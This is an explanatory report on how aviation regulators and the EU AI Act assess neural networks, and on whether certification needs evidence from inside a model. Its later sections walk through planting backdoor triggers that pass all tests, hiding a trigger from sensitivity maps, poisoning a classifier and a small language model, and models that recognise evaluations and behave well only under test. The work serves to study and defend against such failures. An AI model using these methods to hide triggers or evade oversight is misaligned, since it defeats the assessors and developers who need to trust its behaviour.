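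To rule this out, the verifier has to compare every pair of inputs in the region, which requires two copies of the network. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's language for writing properties could not express such comparisons until version 2.0, released in 2026. The new version can also describe several networks at once, which a developer needs for comparing a trained network with its converted form under IMP-06.

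Proving monotonicity for every pair would also let two runs of the network establish robustness for a whole box, however many readings vary. If the estimate can only fall as each reading rises, its highest value in the box is at the corner where all the readings are lowest, and its lowest value is at the opposite corner.

EASA sets the objectives but mostly leaves the choice of methods open. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools to use for concepts such as the ODD. The matches in this table are therefore judgements about the estimator, and EASA has not approved them.

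| Objective | Testing | Formal proof | Run-time monitoring | Interpretability | What remains uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalisation (LM-04, LM-14) | Measures error on bearings kept out of training | Limits from training data are usually too loose | Compares estimates with wear found later | May expose reliance on a quirk of the training data | Kinds of wear missing from the data |
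| Stable training (LM-11) | Compares retrained copies | Compares their certificates | Little | May show whether copies use the same method | Training choices nobody varied |
| Stability (LM-12) | Adds realistic noise to recorded flights | Covers chosen neighbourhoods and ranges | Flags sudden jumps in the estimate | Suggests which readings to test | Most of the ODD between tested and proved regions |
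| Robustness (LM-13) | Tries sensor faults and deliberate attacks | Finds or rules out failures in small regions | Rejects readings outside set limits | Suggests where to attack | Faults that look like normal readings |
| Conversion (IMP-06) | Runs both versions on the same data | Bounds the difference between them | Little | Little | Rounding on the aircraft's computer, if the proof ignores it |
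| Development explainability | Shows which readings change the estimate | Proves which readings fix the estimate, within a radius | Keeps records for investigators | Describes how the network computes the estimate | Whether the description is complete |

Testing contributes to every row, and formal proof adds most where the developers can write down exactly what should happen. Interpretability mainly helps them decide what to test or prove. Monitoring can stop a mechanic from relying on an estimate made outside the conditions the developers have evidence for, but it doesn't prevent the network from making a mistake.

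### Unfinished rules and few approvals

EASA began turning its guidance into rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

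The industry's own standard is also late. A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE published a statement of concerns about AI in 2021 and has since been writing a standard for developing learned systems, numbered ARP6983 (originally AS6983) by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a June presentation from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the end of 2026 as the planned publication date. Christensen and colleagues still called the standard "forthcoming" in August. Researchers have already used its draft objectives to organise a safety case for a Safety Net.

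The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The roadmap contains principles and plans, but no detailed objectives like EASA's. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026), co-written by a researcher at Boeing in Spain, still cited the roadmap's first version in October 2026. The guidelines recommend run-time monitoring and a deterministic fallback, a conventional program that takes over when the network can't be trusted.

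Approvals are harder to find than guidance. In its September 2026 paper, EASA says the industry is exploring AI to assist pilots and air traffic controllers, but it names no approved system. The published successes are mostly research demonstrations. Christensen and colleagues cite studies in which learned systems, including a classifier for runway signs, proved compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C, but they say the standard methods are insufficient at higher levels. Even a design shown to be compatible with Level C is still far from having an authority's approval for a particular aircraft.

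EASA is even more cautious about unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in unlabelled data. Issue 2 initially limits its guidance for unsupervised learning to Level D, where failures have only minor effects, partly because generalisation is harder to demonstrate.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many industries. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Developers must also take measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples.

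Article 15 is binding and names adversarial examples directly, whereas EASA mentions them in non-binding guidance. But Article 15 sets no radius, error rate or test, so it is unclear what "as resilient as possible" requires of an image classifier. Adversarial training could make a network more resilient but lower its ordinary accuracy by several points. Article 15 also protects accuracy, and the Act doesn't specify how to balance the two.

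Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. A developer who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority that objects has to show why the system falls short. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were due to finish the first set by April 2025 but missed the deadline. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess a network's robustness, but the Act doesn't require its use.

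Under the Act as passed, the requirements for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the standards were delayed and developers would otherwise have to comply without them.

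The Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, so these dates don't directly determine when an aircraft manufacturer must comply. Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt to do so. Article 15 will therefore affect networks on aircraft mainly through the aviation rules EASA develops from it.

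### Certificates and evidence from inside the network

Neither Article 15 nor the objectives in Issue 2 require a formal certificate of local robustness. An applicant can propose one as evidence, and EASA expects applicants to need some method of this kind for IMP-06. But an applicant could try to satisfy LM-12 and LM-13 by testing alone, if EASA accepted that the tests covered the ODD well enough.

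No rule described here requires mechanistic interpretability. For development explainability, EASA asks for technical information that meets the needs of engineers and investigators, which might be a record of inputs and outputs or an analysis of which readings mattered. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic and main design choices, which they can do without knowing what any feature in the trained network represents.

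When an independent body assesses a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, it can request access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only if access is necessary and all other reasonable ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. The Act does not specify a method for examining the parameters.

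## Two models that pass the same tests: whether approval needs evidence from inside

Under the AI Act, an assessor gets a model's parameters only as a last resort. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that test results are never sufficient for one kind of failure, because two models can give identical answers throughout testing and very different answers afterwards. Shakhovska et al. conclude that certifying a model against such failures requires access to how it reaches its answers.

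### An input that is always zero during testing

The proof uses two models that differ in a single weight. Suppose a sound model calculates

s = 2a − 1.5b + 1.2c − d + 0.8e

from five inputs, and answers "yes" if s is above zero and "no" otherwise. The compromised model calculates s + 8v, where v is a sixth input that the sound model ignores. We can think of v as a sensor's fault signal that never came on while engineers were collecting data. In every test case v is 0, so 8v is 0 and the two models give the same score.

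Take a case where a = 0.5, b = 1, c = 0, d = 1 and e = 0.5:

| | Sound model | Compromised model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v = 0 | −1.1, "no" | −1.1, "no" |
| v = 1 | −1.1, "no" | 6.9, "yes" |

Shakhovska and colleagues use the term "prediction-side certificate" for any measure that depends only on the test inputs, their correct labels and the model's answers. Examples include accuracy and calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. Every such measure must be the same for both models because it is calculated from the same numbers.

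In a numerical test with a planted weight of 8, both models were right on 82.4% of test cases. When v became active, the sound model stayed at 82.4% and the compromised one fell to 40.9%. Better statistical methods can't distinguish the two models from their test data, because the data are the same for both. A method that raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models will also flag only 5% of compromised ones.

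The models do differ in their sensitivities, meaning how much the score changes per unit change in each input. For a linear model, these are the weights. Shakhovska and colleagues define a model's fidelity as the cosine similarity between its sensitivities and those of a reference model. The sound model is its own reference, so its fidelity is 1. The compromised model's fidelity is 0.36 with the weights above and was 0.19 in the numerical test, where the fitted weights on the other inputs were presumably smaller.

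### An input that is almost always zero

A second theorem covers inputs that are occasionally on during testing. If the variance of v is at most ε², the gap between the two models on any prediction-side measure shrinks to zero as ε approaches zero, while the gap in fidelity remains. For a signal that is either 0 or 1, ε = 0.1 means it is on in about 1% of cases.

Suppose it is on in 100 of 10,000 test cases, and the accuracies are the same as in the numerical test. The compromised model's overall accuracy is then 82.0% instead of 82.4%, a difference nobody would notice. But a tester could still find the problem in the test data by looking at those 100 cases separately, where accuracy is about 41%.

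Rarer signals are a harder problem, because the test data may not include a single case with the signal on.

### Looking outside the test data

Both theorems apply only to data drawn from the test distribution, as Shakhovska and colleagues make clear. But they class certified robustness as prediction-side evidence, which doesn't fit their own definition, because a verifier's proof also covers inputs that no test case contains.

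Suppose each of the six inputs in the case above can change by up to 0.1. The sound model's score can rise by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 1 + 0.8) = 0.65, from −1.1 to −0.45, so the answer stays "no" and the verifier issues a certificate. The compromised model's score can rise by another 0.8, to 0.35, so the verifier finds a counterexample. The two models agree on every test case, but only the sound one gets a certificate. The verifier needs the weights to do this, but nobody has to understand them.

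Randomised smoothing can distinguish the models without access to the weights, because the noise it adds also changes v. Ignoring sampling error, the guaranteed radius for this case is 0.36 for the sound model and 0.13 for the compromised one. A simpler method is to run each model once with v set to 1.

Shakhovska and colleagues argue that if outsiders can use a model only through a vendor's interface, nobody can certify it against this kind of failure before it is in use. That holds if testers may use only the test distribution. But a tester who can choose the inputs can switch on each unused signal and see how the model responds, although this is practical only when there are few signals.

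Someone also has to decide whether v should affect the answer, because neither a verifier nor a list of sensitivities can determine that. If v signals a fire, for example, a weight of 8 may be right.

### A trigger that sensitivity maps miss

A small change to the compromised model hides the problem from sensitivity maps too. Replace 8v with

16 × ReLU(v − 0.5).

This is still 0 when v is 0 and 8 when v is 1. But it is flat near v = 0, so the model's sensitivity to v is zero in every test case. Its sensitivity map on the test data is now identical to the sound model's.

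| Method | Needs the weights | Finds 8v | Finds 16 × ReLU(v − 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any measure on the test data | No | No | No |
| Running the model with v = 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verifier, all inputs within 0.1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verifier, v anywhere from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivities at the test cases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading the formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most important difference between the methods in this table is whether they include inputs with v switched on. Only reading the formula finds both triggers without trying such inputs, and this works because the model is tiny.

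Shakhovska and colleagues also planted triggers in trained models. One was a linear classifier that predicts from the text of a Telegram message whether people will forward it widely. They added a rare cue to 80% of the widely forwarded messages in the training data. Adding the cue to other messages then made the classifier label 88% of them as widely forwarded, compared with 28% for a model trained on clean data. On validation messages that contained the cue in the same proportions as the training data, accuracy rose from 73% to 89%, so the poisoned model looked better than the clean one.

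The paper presents the sensitivity profile as the only signal that tracked the attack. Its distance from the clean profile rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the number of poisoned messages increased. But the paper elsewhere sets the limit for this distance at 0.20, so even the most heavily poisoned model would have passed. Measuring the distance also requires a clean model for comparison, which an assessor usually doesn't have. The individual weights were more revealing, since half of the 20 text fragments whose influence grew most came from the cue.

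The method failed on a language model. Shakhovska and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on the same task and put a trigger phrase in 20% of one class's training texts. The trigger then worked 99% of the time. They audited the model on clean texts with integrated gradients, a method that divides the credit for an answer among the tokens of the text. The audit found nothing, because a phrase that isn't in the text gets no credit. They report this as a boundary case. An audit of a text containing the trigger might have exposed it, but anyone with such a text could have seen the answer change without an audit.

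Finding an unknown three-token phrase by trial is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion such phrases. Gradients can guide the search if part of the phrase slightly changes the model's output. If the output changes only when all three tokens are present, as with ReLU(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ − 2) when each v is 0 or 1, then adding any one of them to a clean text has no effect.

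An assessor who has the weights may therefore still miss a trigger, even though it must be in them. If cryptographers are right that someone could scramble a network beyond practical analysis, a skilled attacker could hide a trigger from any assessor.

### Listing every feature

The most ambitious hope for interpretability is to understand a large model as fully as we can understand a tiny one by reading its formula. Elhage and colleagues described this idea, now known as enumerative safety, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Researchers would list every feature a model can represent, work out what each one does, and check that none, alone or in combination, produces a dangerous behaviour such as deliberate deception. Because a model's features depend on its weights and not on which texts researchers test, a complete list could support a claim about every input, including those nobody has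 thought of.

The list of features would have to be complete, and current methods give no reason to expect that. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from the model's activations on a sample of text. Suppose the sample never contains the trigger, and a compromised model has exactly the same activations as a sound one on all other text. Autoencoders trained on the two models then learn the same features. The separation theorem therefore applies to the list of features as well as to accuracy.

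Checking combinations of features would also be a huge task. The GPT-2 autoencoder that Ladner and Althoff studied has 24,576 features for one layer, or about 302 million pairs. Features can also stop activating when somebody rewords a sentence.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability will become reliable enough to rule out deception in a very capable model. Sparse autoencoders leave part of a model's activations unexplained and can miss features, so failing to find a sign of deception is weak evidence that there is none. Nanda doesn't expect behavioural tests to rule it out either, because such a model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

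Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth using as one safeguard among several. How much it adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 3% of dangerous models pass both. If the internal check misses every dangerous model that the tests miss, it adds nothing and 10% still pass both. The internal check might catch a model that behaves well because it recognises tests, since the recognition has to happen somewhere inside the model. Both would probably miss a trigger that is absent from all the available text.

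Some evidence suggests that access to a model's internals helps auditors find hidden problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did searching the training data, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed by itself. The teams also knew they were looking for a problem, whereas an assessor has to decide what it means when a team finds nothing.

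### Risk reports in place of certificates

The most capable language models have no equivalent of an aircraft's certificate. Instead, their developers publish their own assessments and sometimes invite outsiders to review them. In an early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

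Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much more structured. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight main claims, several of which concern the problem of the silent input:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight undetected.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
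- The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
- The risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately is low.

The compromised model with its silent input is a simple case of context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that some forms of it may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect", and that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If a model can recognise evaluations, its recognition that it is not being tested would also be a signal that stays off throughout testing.

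For the claim about misalignment everywhere, the company relies on experience with earlier models, experiments in deliberately training models to be misaligned, an analysis of its actual training process, and an assessment of the finished models. Interpretability could contribute to that assessment, but none of the eight claims is about which features the models contain. The company also states its argument in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", whereas aviation authorities set numerical targets.

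METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on the safeguards or alignment training working. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

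A developer can argue that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited, without evidence from inside the model. A hidden tendency to attempt a catastrophic plan matters less if the model couldn't carry it out. But this argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and the developer then has to show that the tendency is absent or that safeguards would stop the model from acting on it.

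The review was also limited as evidence, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, although it redacted nothing. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Wider access like this can improve an assessment even if nobody interprets a model's features.

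In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

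By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the supporting safeguards: alignment training and tests, isolated environments, monitoring, and systems that block dangerous actions. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Interpretability could help with the alignment tests, but isolation and the halt system don't depend on understanding the model's features. They limit what a model can do when it behaves unexpectedly, much as a conventional fallback program does on an aircraft.

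Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. She also finds companies' claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

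Evidence from interpretability would be difficult to publish in this way. A company can release a list of labeled features, but outsiders can't check whether the labels are right, or whether a feature is missing, unless they can run experiments on the model's internals. For the most capable models, the company has to give them that access.
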